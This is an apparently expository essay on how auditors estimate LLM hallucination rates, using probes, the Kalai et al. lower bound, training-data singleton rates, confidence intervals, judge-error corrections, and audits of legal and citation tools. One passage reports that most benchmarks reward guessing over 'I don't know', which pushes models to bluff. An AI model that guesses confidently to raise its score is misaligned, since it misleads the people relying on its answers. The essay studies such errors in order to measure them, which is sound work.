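The headline figures somewhat overstate how well the probes detect hallucination, because the six generators had very different hallucination rates, from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for a Mistral model. A probe can raise its score just by recognizing which kind of response tends to come from a worse generator. When AUC is measured within each generator and then averaged, the best probe's score falls from 0.894 to 0.857. For GPT-4 alone, it is 0.811.

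#### What does an auditor lose without the generator's hidden states?

Rathmayr and colleagues report that leaving a generator's responses out of the probe's training data lowered AUC by at most about 0.02. This suggests that a probe can work on a generator it hasn't seen before, at least among the six they tested, which all date from 2023. They didn't compare their probe with one that reads the generator's own hidden states, so the 0.02 doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost without access to those states.

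Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, come closer to measuring that loss. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. On the full test sets, a model's own states gave no general advantage. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe using the other model's states could do well by predicting whether that other model would succeed.

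When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. This suggests that a model's internals hold some private information about what it remembers. But these probes used only the question, and an auditor can also give the observer the answer.

Experiments that include the answer give little sign that an auditor loses much by seeing only the text. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states could predict correctness before a model had stated its answer, with an AUC of 0.758 against 0.515 for surface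 features of the text. But a language model trained to read the same text predicted correctness better than those features did, and across questions the hidden states didn't beat every such model.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to find the exact token at which a hallucination begins. On text from a 7-billion-parameter generator, a 1.7-billion-parameter observer did slightly better than a probe on the generator's own states, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.242 compared with 0.221 (guessing would score 0.005). This is weak evidence that observers have an advantage, because the test included only 57 such tokens and the generator's own states did better with simpler classifiers.

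#### The supplied documents define the target

The observer in *Grounding Probes* has an important advantage over the supervisor in the Yamamoto example, because it can read the documents that determine K. The probe was also trained on thousands of responses labeled as supported or unsupported.

Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes, without any documents, to predict whether answers to general questions were correct. On the same 2,700 responses, these probes had AUCs of only 0.642 to 0.723. The training labels and some technical settings also differed, so the missing documents may explain only part of the drop.

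Given Dr Yamamoto's paper, an observer could judge whether a chatbot had summarized it faithfully, but not whether the paper was genuine.

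## Using the generator's probabilities and training data

An auditor can use token entropy to choose which answers to check, and the probabilities of whole strings to put a lower bound on how often the model hallucinates. With the training data, the auditor can forecast hallucination before the model has produced any output.

The main result comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). It is most useful for base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have not been trained further to be helpful.

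### Turning a generator into a classifier

A finite set of plausible strings is divided into the valid strings, V, which are in the target set K, and the errors, E, which are not. The training text comes from a distribution p that gives errors zero probability. The model gives each string x a probability p̂(x), so its hallucination rate is p̂(E), the total probability of the errors.

Now consider a test called "Is-It-Valid". A fair coin decides whether the test shows a valid string drawn from p or an error drawn uniformly from E. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier, which accepts x as valid if

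p̂(x) > 1/|E|

where |E| is the number of errors. This threshold is the probability each error would have if the model produced only errors, all equally often. Let m be the probability that the classifier is wrong on this test. Kalai and colleagues proved that

hallucination rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If A is the set of strings above the threshold, then δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the gap between the share of the model's outputs in A and the share of training text in A.

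Ignoring leap years, a birthday question has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If the classifier is wrong 20% of the time and δ is 0.02, the hallucination rate is at least 2 × 0.20 − 0.003 − 0.02, or about 0.38.

A second version of the theorem covers prompts. Its test pairs a prompt with either an answer from the training distribution or a random wrong answer. For birthdays, the classifier accepts a date if the model gives it a probability above 1/364 for that person. "I don't know" counts as a second valid response, which lowers the bound by only about 0.003 here.

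### Why the bound holds

The test shows each error with probability 1/(2|E|). The classifier accepts an error only if the model produces it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as high. Adding these up, the model's total probability on accepted errors is at least twice the probability that the test leads to a wrongful acceptance.

Now suppose the classifier rejects a valid string. Let B be the set of strings at or below the threshold. The test draws from p half the time, so p(B) is twice the chance of a wrongful rejection. By the definition of δ, the model gives B a probability of at least p(B) − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this falls on valid strings, because B contains at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, falls on errors. Adding the two results gives the bound.

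The bound is nearly exact for a model that has learned nothing about birthdays and gives every date a probability of 1/365. Every date is below the threshold, so δ is 0, and the classifier rejects them all and is wrong half the time. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the true error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

This example also shows that a calibrated model can be useless. A weather forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated if it rains on 30% of days, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

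Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small for base models because training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. If we multiply the probability of every string above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s has size δ at s = 1. So if δ isn't zero, a slightly larger or smaller s would reduce the loss, which means further training could easily improve the model. This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment.

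### What an auditor can do with the bound

In favorable cases, an auditor can calculate the bound without labeling any of the model's outputs. For birthdays, the auditor can take true statements, change the dates to create false ones, and count the classifier's mistakes. To estimate δ, the auditor compares how often samples from the training distribution and the model's outputs exceed the threshold. It's best to use samples the model hasn't trained on, because it may give memorized strings unusually high probabilities. The method also requires the number of possible errors, which nobody knows for a free-form answer such as a biography.

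The inequality can also be turned round:

m ≤ (hallucination rate + |V|/|E| + δ) / 2

If an auditor has measured a birthday hallucination rate of 0.10 and δ is again 0.02, the classifier's error is at most about 0.06. A well-calibrated model that rarely hallucinates must therefore have probabilities that separate valid strings from random errors. But this version can't be used to find the hallucination rate, because the auditor has to know both it and δ already.

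It also does not show that the classifier would catch the model's own mistakes. Suppose that for every person, a model gives the right birthday 90% of the time and one particular wrong date 10% of the time. The classifier accepts that wrong date because 10% is far above 1/364. The test rarely includes that date, since a wrong date drawn at random matches it only once in 364 draws on average. The classifier is therefore wrong on only 0.14% of test strings, yet it accepts every false answer the model gives. The lower bound on the hallucination rate is 0, although the true rate is 10%.

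### Forecasting the rate from the training data

The classifier is bound to do badly on arbitrary facts, such as strangers' birthdays, because they follow no pattern that a model could learn. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had already given a way to forecast hallucinations about such facts. The later paper extends this method to prompts and to models that can say "I don't know".

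The forecast is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of birthdays. They mention 100 people eight times each and another 200 people once each. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%. (It is a share of the examples. Two thirds of the *people* appear only once.)

If we remove one example at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining examples never mention the person it describes. The next example from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of describing someone new. This way of estimating the probability of unseen cases goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

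If users' questions follow the same distribution, about 20% of them will ask for a birthday missing from the training data. A calibrated model answers such questions about as often as they are answered in the training text, so it has to guess, and 364 of every 365 random guesses are wrong. The forecast hallucination rate is therefore about 20%.

The formal guarantee is weaker for small data sets. With N training examples, singleton rate sr and at least e wrong answers to every prompt, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

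hallucination rate ≥ sr − 2/e − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at 0.02, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate for birthdays is about 6% for a million examples and 16% for 100 million. For 10,000 examples, the formula guarantees no minimum above zero. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated algorithm that memorizes the answers it has seen and guesses the rest at random. Its hallucination rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate, so no theorem could guarantee a minimum much above the singleton rate for every calibrated model.

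The forecast depends on several conditions:

- The facts are arbitrary, so the training data give no clue to the ones they leave out.
- The model is calibrated.
- The training text is true, and the questions come from the same distribution.
- The auditor has the training data and can count how often each fact appears.

Most outside auditors can't meet the last condition, since developers rarely release their training data. Counting is also difficult because the theorem assumes only one way to write each fact, while real texts use many. An auditor who counts identical sentences would mistake a fact repeated in different words for a set of singletons and make the forecast too high.

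#### How well does the forecast work?

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the forecast on models whose training data they controlled. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts. Each fact listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

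The singleton rate alone would have overestimated hallucinations by a factor of about two. This is consistent with the theorem because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, which rose with the singleton rate.

Miao and Kearns trained small language models on invented biographies. At a singleton rate of about 28%, they made one model overconfident by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training. Its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucinations, and repetition at the start reduced them by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns found that the relationship varied too much between models and data sets to serve as an equation. An auditor could reasonably use the singleton rate to predict which topics will produce the most hallucinations, but shouldn't report it as the hallucination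 rate.

#### Does the model have to be calibrated?

Even if miscalibration can reduce hallucinations, Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration isn't enough to eliminate them. They assume that true statements are rare and that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If at most one unseen statement in 1,000 is true, then on average at least 99.9% of the unseen statements a model produces are false, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone won't solve the problem as long as the model's innovation rate, the probability that it produces a statement outside its training data, stays above zero.

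An auditor with the training data could search it for each output and use the share of statements not found there to forecast the hallucination rate. But the result is an average over the possible sets of facts. Das and Srivastava point out that sources with different facts could have produced the same training data, so the data alone doesn't determine how much a particular model hallucinates.

The assumption about unseen statements is also unrealistic in fields with learnable patterns. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replace it with a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. If each statement on the frontier has a probability between α and β of being true, the model's expected ratio of true statements (discoveries) to false ones (hallucinations) on the frontier is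 between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). For example, the model makes on average one discovery per hallucination if the probability is one half, and one per four hallucinations if it is one fifth.

Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. Models whose training data had more singletons made more correct proposals that were not in that data. A high singleton rate is therefore a sign that a model will produce novel statements, but the share of these that is false depends on the field.

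### Why the forecast doesn't carry over to chatbots

Most people use models that have been further trained, for example by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The theorem still applies to these models, but it gives a useful minimum only if δ is small, and this training no longer aims only to minimize cross-entropy loss. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated and that reinforcement learning made it less so.

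If further training taught the birthday model to answer "I don't know" about everyone missing from its data, its hallucination rate could fall from 20% to 0%, and δ would rise to about 0.20, so the theorem would no longer guarantee any errors. Hallucinations aren't inevitable, as Kalai and colleagues illustrate with a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

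Further training can also preserve guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so on those a model with any chance of being right would score better on average by guessing. The singleton rate doesn't show which of these effects is stronger in a given chatbot. A chatbot that can search the web also may not need to have memorized the fact.

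An auditor can still test a chatbot's calibration without seeing its probabilities. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. The auditor repeats the test with different values of t and checks whether the model's accuracy on the questions it answers stays above t. A model that is right on only 70% of its answers at t = 0.9 is overconfident.

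### Is generating harder than judging?

Kalai and colleagues conclude that generating valid outputs is at least as hard as classifying outputs as valid or invalid. This seems to conflict with the results on learning in the limit, where generation is possible for every countable collection but auditing from true examples often isn't.

One reason for the difference is breadth, meaning how much of K the generator covers. A generator that avoids most of K can be reliable and still classify strings poorly. Suppose there are 1,000 valid strings, all equally common in the training text, and 100,000 errors. A generator that produces only ten of the valid strings never hallucinates. As a classifier, it rejects the other 990, so it is wrong 49.5% of the time on the Is-It-Valid test. But δ is 0.99, because the ten strings make up all of the outputs and only 1% of the training text. The bound is therefore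 slightly below zero, which is consistent with a generator that never hallucinates.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator also sacrifices breadth. Panigrahi and colleagues note that for some collections, its outputs make up a zero share of the target language K. A later algorithm guarantees a share of one half, the best possible, for every countable collection.

A generator can achieve full breadth without hallucinating only when K can be identified, at least for the generators that Kalavasis and colleagues studied. This is because a learner could test whether a string is in K by checking whether it is a training example or a possible output of such a generator, and could use the answers to identify K. The same limit applies if the generator may miss any finite number of valid strings, provided that its output set eventually stops changing. Since auditing from true examples also requires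 identification, generating with full breadth is no easier than auditing.

Allowing a generator to hallucinate doesn't always increase its breadth. Panigrahi and colleagues constructed an uncountable collection on which a generator can eventually stop making errors, but no generator can guarantee covering a positive share of K, however many errors it is allowed.

The two frameworks also use different data and measure errors differently. A third framework, in *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026), explicitly requires breadth.

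| | Generation in the limit | Bound of Kalai and colleagues | Learning to sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | True examples in an order chosen by an adversary | Independent draws from error-free text | Independent draws in which every member of K is equally likely |
| Measure of error | Whether errors eventually stop | Share of outputs that are false | Distance between the outputs' distribution and the uniform distribution on K |
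| Must the generator cover K? | No | Only as far as calibration requires | Yes, nearly all of it |

The distance in the last column is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of strings. If it is at most 5%, then at most 5% of the outputs are false and the generator leaves out at most 5% of K. A learner could avoid hallucinations by producing only strings that belong to every candidate consistent with the examples, but it might then cover very little of K and fail this test.

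True examples are more informative in this framework than in the in-the-limit setting. Every member of K is equally likely to be sampled, so if a large group of strings never appears in a big sample, most of it is probably outside K. A learner with unlimited computing time can succeed on any collection in this finite setting.

A classifier that is rarely wrong can still be a poor basis for a generator. Suppose 1,000 of a billion strings are valid, and a classifier accepts those 1,000 and 99,000 others. It is wrong on only about 0.01% of all strings, but if a generator picks at random from the accepted strings, 99% of its outputs are invalid, because the wrongly accepted strings far outnumber the valid ones.

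*PAC Learning to Sample* also gives a case, found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in which learning to classify is easy but learning to generate is practically impossible. The case uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. K consists of messages with valid signatures, and the learner trains on randomly chosen examples. An auditor with the public key could judge every output correctly, but a learner that could produce new members of K could forge signatures.

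## Estimating the hallucination rate from a labelled sample

Forecasts from probabilities or training data depend on conditions that few outside auditors can check. An auditor who can sample a model's outputs and get them labeled can measure the hallucination rate directly:

1. Fix the claim, the model version, the settings and the distribution of prompts that the rate should represent.
2. Choose the number of outputs, n, in advance.
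3. Draw n prompts at random from that distribution and put each one to the model in a new conversation.
4. Label every output as valid or hallucinated, following a written rule.
5. Report the share of hallucinated outputs with an interval around it.

If the share in the sample is r̂, the usual 95% interval is

r̂ ± 1.96 × √(r̂(1 − r̂)/n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this formula for tests of language models. The 95% means that if auditors repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Many published evaluations still give a single number with no interval, according to *evalci* (2026).

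Turned round, the formula gives the sample size needed for a margin of error d:

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / d²

For a rate near 10% and a margin of 2 percentage points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 864 outputs. A margin of 1 point requires about 3,457, because halving the margin quadruples the required sample. An auditor with no estimate of the rate can assume 50%, which requires the largest sample, about 2,401 outputs for a margin of 2 points.

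The interval accounts for chance in which prompts were sampled. *New Report*, published in 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Population accuracy is more uncertain, so a clear difference between two models on the fixed set may not be clear for the population. An audit of what users see is normally about the population.

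### Why the impossibility theorem doesn't apply

For most collections of candidate languages, no auditor with only true examples can pass the containment test, yet 864 labels are enough to estimate the hallucination rate here. Each label shows whether an output is in K, which the auditor in the theorem may not ask. The auditor here also needs only a rough estimate of the fraction of outputs that are valid, rather than a decision on whether *every* output is, and accepts a 5% chance that the interval misses the true rate.

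Suppose the candidates for K are the set of all positive whole numbers and, for each n, the set of even numbers plus the first n odd ones. If K is the even numbers plus the first 450 odd ones, and the generator prints each number from 1 to 1,000 equally often, then 50 of those numbers are false and the hallucination rate is 5%. An auditor who labels 864 outputs will find about 43 false ones and report a rate of roughly 5%, give or take 1.5 points. The calculation doesn't use the list of candidates or the number of strings the generator can produce, so 864 outputs would be enough however many possible answers a model had.

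Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, give an example that clearly shows the value of a label. A learner has to choose between two finished models, one whose outputs are all true and one whose outputs are all false. The learner has seen only true training examples that neither model ever produces. It cannot tell which model is which from any number of these examples, but it could from a single label on one output.

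The method still needs someone who can judge single outputs, and a generator that stays the same while the auditor samples it.

### When the sample contains no errors

The usual normal-approximation formula for a confidence interval is unreliable when errors are rare. If all 20 outputs in a sample are valid, it gives an interval of 0% to 0%, even though the model could still make errors on other outputs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using such intervals for samples of fewer than a few hundred data points.

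An exact limit is easy to calculate in this case. If the true rate is r, the chance that n independent outputs are all valid is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Any higher rate would produce at least one error in more than 95% of such samples.

| Outputs, all valid | 95% upper limit on the rate |
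|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% |

If 300 labelled outputs contain no hallucinations, they support the claim that the hallucination rate is below 1%. Supporting a claim of below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 outputs with no hallucinations. At half an hour per label, the first audit takes 150 hours and the second takes 15,000, or about eight years of full-time work for one person.

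The same reasoning covers samples with a few errors. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) defines the exact upper limit, the Clopper–Pearson bound, as the highest error rate that would give at least a 5% chance of seeing no more errors than the auditor found. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, an auditor needs 299 outputs if none is false, 473 if one is and 628 if two are.

These limits assume perfect labels. If the labeler misses one false output in five, the limit rises from 3/n to 3.75/n, and a sample of 300 outputs with none labelled false supports only the claim that the hallucination rate is below 1.25%.

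When errors are very rare, uniform sampling requires too many labelled outputs to be practical. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) considers models that should fail at most once in 100,000 attempts, which would take about 300,000 error-free outputs to confirm. It suggests using the patterns that failures follow. An auditor who suspects that certain prompts cause most errors can sample those prompts more heavily, then reweight the results to match each prompt's share of normal use. This reduces the number of labels needed if the suspicion is right. Every prompt must still have some chance of selection, or the audit will miss errors on the excluded prompts.

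### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Expert labels are slow, so auditors often use a program or another language model as the judge. Such judges make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of valid outputs that it passes. The flagged share f therefore mixes correct flags with false alarms:

f = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

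Solving for the true rate gives

r = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of outputs. The true rate is then about (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 9.3%. If the judge flags 5%, the corrected rate is 0%, because a judge with this specificity would flag 5% of the outputs of a model that never hallucinates. With this judge, the flagged share overstates the true rate when that rate is below 20% and understates it when it is above 20%.

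#### Uncertainty about the judge

The auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from outputs that people have also labeled, and errors in those estimates carry over to the rate. If people labeled m₁ hallucinated and m₀ valid outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ f(1 − f)/n + r² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ + (1 − r)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ ] / (sens + spec − 1)²

The first term comes from the sample of outputs and the other two from the judge. Dividing by 0.75² increases all three terms, and so the variance, by nearly 80%.

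The table continues the example with a flagged share of 12% and compares several ways to spend 200 human labels.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Judge rates 1,000 outputs; its error rates are known exactly | 6.6% to 12.0% |
| Judge rates 1,000 outputs; people label 100 hallucinated and 100 valid ones to measure its errors | 3.4% to 15.2% |
| The same, but the judge rates unlimited outputs | 4.1% to 14.6% |
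| People label 200 random outputs; no judge | 5.3% to 13.4% |
| People label 200 random outputs; the judge rates those and 1,000 more | 6.1% to 12.5% |

Uncertainty about the judge more than doubles the width of the interval, and running the judge on more outputs hardly helps. The auditor would have got a narrower interval by dropping the judge and having people label 200 random outputs. Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be to beat human labels alone, assuming it is equally good at both tasks and has rated unlimited outputs. It has to be right about 93% of the time when the true rate is 10%, and about 99% of the time when the true rate is 1%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark.

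The last row uses a different method, PPI++. It starts from the rate that people found in their random sample, then adjusts it according to whether the judge flagged a larger or smaller share of outputs in the large sample than in the small one. A bad judge gets little weight, so it harms the estimate less than it would with Rogan–Gladen. In the simulations in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), PPI++ was more reliable than Rogan–Gladen.

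The corrected rate can be negative, which usually means that the estimate of specificity is too low. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one test of film recommendations estimated specificity from only 3 labels, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. The labelers could also see the judge's verdict, which may have biased their labels toward it, so labelers should work without seeing the verdict.

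*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction carefully to a different task. A model classified pairs of comments on scientific papers by whether they made the same point. On pairs that people had labeled, it correctly classified 61 of 70 matches and 91 of 94 non-matches. To get an interval, the researchers resampled the papers with replacement, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity to reflect the small number of labels, and recalculated the corrected rate. They did this 10,000 times and reported the middle 95% of the results.

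#### Reusing a judge's error rates

Measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model would save labels, but assumes the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on every model's answers. Fiedler tested this assumption on biology questions answered by two models. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's, which is barely better than guessing. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate.

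Reference checkers have the same problem. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 6,475 real and 2,967 fake citations to test them. The "generated" part has 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 fakes, which the team made by altering or inventing details such as titles and authors. The "real-world" part has 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones from actual manuscripts. The team labelled the references by inspecting, by hand, evidence that software had collected online. A reference to an existing paper can count as fake if, for example, it names the wrong authors.

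| Checker | Fakes caught, generated | Fakes caught, real-world | Genuine references flagged, generated | Genuine references flagged, real-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 78% | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 75% | 94% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 72% | 17% | 47% |
| CiteAudit's own system | 97% | 95% | 4% | 5% |

GPT-5.2 made no false alarms on the generated set, but on the real-world set it flagged 52% of all references as fake when only 14% were. Correcting the 52% with its error rates from the generated set raises the estimate to 57%.

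Shi and colleagues argue that their generated fakes are realistic because GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught the same share of fakes in both sets. That comparison omits the genuine references, on which GPTZero's false alarms nearly tripled. Real reference lists contain abbreviations, missing fields and outdated preprint details, which may confuse a checker that does well on clean entries, so an auditor should measure a checker's errors on a random sample of the outputs it will be used to check. The 14% reflects how the team assembled the benchmark and isn't a hallucination rate for any model or journal.

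### What can go wrong with the sample

A confidence interval covers only random error. If the prompts don't represent normal use, a larger sample gives a narrower interval around the wrong rate. The auditor can check for this by comparing the topics and lengths of the test prompts with those of a sample of real prompts, and by reweighting the results to match. If reweighting changes the estimated rate a lot, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of prompts.

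Repeated looks at the data also bias the result. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% has a 4.9% chance of producing 300 clean outputs, which is within the 5% the method allows. But if the auditor finds a reason to start again after every failed attempt, the chance of passing within five attempts is 22%. Stopping as soon as the interval drops below a threshold has a similar effect. An odd sample size that nobody announced beforehand is therefore a reason for suspicion. An auditor who needs five looks can divide the 5% among them and use a 99% limit each time, which raises the zero-error limit from 3/n to about 4.6/n.

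Outputs from the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together. If each prompt yields m outputs whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 answers of 10 references each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 1,000 references give about as much information as 270 independent ones. Errors concentrated in a few answers are a sign of this correlation. Resampling whole answers instead of single references gives an interval that accounts for it. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Similarly, asking the same question repeatedly reduces the noise from the model's random choices but not the uncertainty from the auditor's choice of questions.

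The model may also change during or after the audit, and a rate measured on one version can't be carried over to the next. A newer version isn't necessarily better. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that invented references fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Haiku. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the free default in ChatGPT. About 25% of the case citations from early models were false, compared with 1.23% for a GPT-4o release from mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. An auditor can detect a change by recording the version with each output and repeating some prompts at the end.

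Finally, an average can hide a topic on which the model does badly. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) found error rates of 29–35% on claims about time in commercial contracts and 65–74% on claims about liability thresholds and the scope of obligations, so a single overall rate would describe neither group. Breaking the results down by topic reveals such gaps, but rare topics have too few outputs for a precise estimate. A topic that makes up 1% of prompts contributes about 9 of 864 outputs, and even if all 9 are valid, the upper limit on its hallucination rate is 28%. For rare topics that matter, the auditor has to draw extra prompts.

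### A worked audit of references

Suppose a university library offers students a chatbot and wants to know how often the chatbot invents references. The counts in this example are hypothetical.

The library will count a reference as hallucinated if it matches no existing publication, and will count wrong page numbers and misspelled names separately. It would withdraw the chatbot if the hallucination rate were clearly above 5%.

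The auditor draws prompts at random from last term's requests for literature, removes personal details, and enters each prompt in a new conversation with the chatbot. The auditor plans to stop once 1,000 answers contain references. This takes 1,060 prompts, and the auditor reports the 60 answers without references separately. The auditor then picks one reference at random from each of the 1,000 answers. This avoids clustering of references from the same answer, but gives an answer with 3 references as much weight as one with 30. The rate is therefore the chance that a random reference in a random answer is invented.

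A program looks up all 1,000 references in a catalogue and flags 120 that it can't find. To label the sample, librarians then search by hand for all 120 and for 440 chosen at random from the 880 that the program found. They see the references in mixed order, without the program's results.

| Program's verdict | References | Checked by librarians | Found to be invented | Estimated total invented |
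|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 120 | 75 | 75 |
| Passed | 880 | 440 | 10 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 560 | 85 | 95 |

The librarians checked half of the 880 passed references and found 10 invented ones, so the auditor estimates that 20 of the 880 are invented. (The program might pass an invented reference if its title resembles that of a real work.) Adding the 75 confirmed flags gives 95 invented references out of 1,000, an estimated rate of 9.5%. Reporting the flagged share would have given 12%, and counting only confirmed flags would have given 7.5%.

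**The interval.** Two sources of error matter here, the choice of the 1,000 references and the choice of which passed ones to check:

variance = 0.095 × 0.905/1,000 + 0.88² × (10/440) × (430/440) × (1/440 − 1/880)

The first term is about 0.000086 and the second about 0.000020. The square root of their sum is 0.0103, so the 95% interval is 9.5% ± 2.0 points, or 7.5% to 11.5%. If the librarians had checked 560 random references without using the program, the margin would have been 2.4 points. The auditor also didn't need to get the program's error rates from another source.

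The chatbot's reported version did not change, and the rate was similar on the first and last days. Local history stood out among the subjects, so the librarians then checked all 40 references on it and found that 14 were invented, or 35%, with an interval from about 20% to 50%.

The whole interval lies above the 5% threshold, so the library withdraws the chatbot. If the threshold had been 10%, the audit would have been inconclusive, because the interval includes rates above and below 10%. The result applies only to this version of the chatbot and to requests like last term's. It doesn't show how often the real references support the claims attached to them.

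### Audits of deployed products

The best-known audit of this kind tested legal research tools that look up documents before answering. For *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the tests, which rules out choosing questions by their results. The questions covered general legal research (80), law that differs by place or time (70), simple facts about cases (30) and questions with a false premise (22). A response counted as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim.

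| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

With 202 questions, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for the two tools with rates of 17% and 6.5 for Westlaw's tool, at 33%, so Westlaw's did clearly worse than the other two. It also wrote the longest answers, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. Its errors were often hard to spot. In one answer, it cited a real Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the Court had held. Searching a catalogue to confirm that the case exists would not have caught this error.

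The researchers labeled every response by hand. A fourth labeler, working only from the written rules, relabeled 48 of them and agreed with the original label 85.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77 out of a maximum of 1. That is good agreement for a difficult task, but the published intervals leave out the uncertainty from disagreement on about one response in seven. The researchers chose the mix of questions to probe weaknesses, so the rates may differ from what a typical lawyer sees.

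Newer studies of legal systems show how much the measured hallucination rate depends on what is counted. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight research systems, not commercial products, on European data protection law and a national civil code. The system with the lowest rate of unsupported claims combined GPT-5 with a keyword search. On data protection law, only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported, but each answer contained about 18 claims, and 20% of answers included at least one unsupported claim. Counting only claims that contradicted the reference answer lowered this to 11%. The benchmark had only 13 false-premise questions, so even a system that answered all of them correctly could have a true error rate as high as 21% on such questions.

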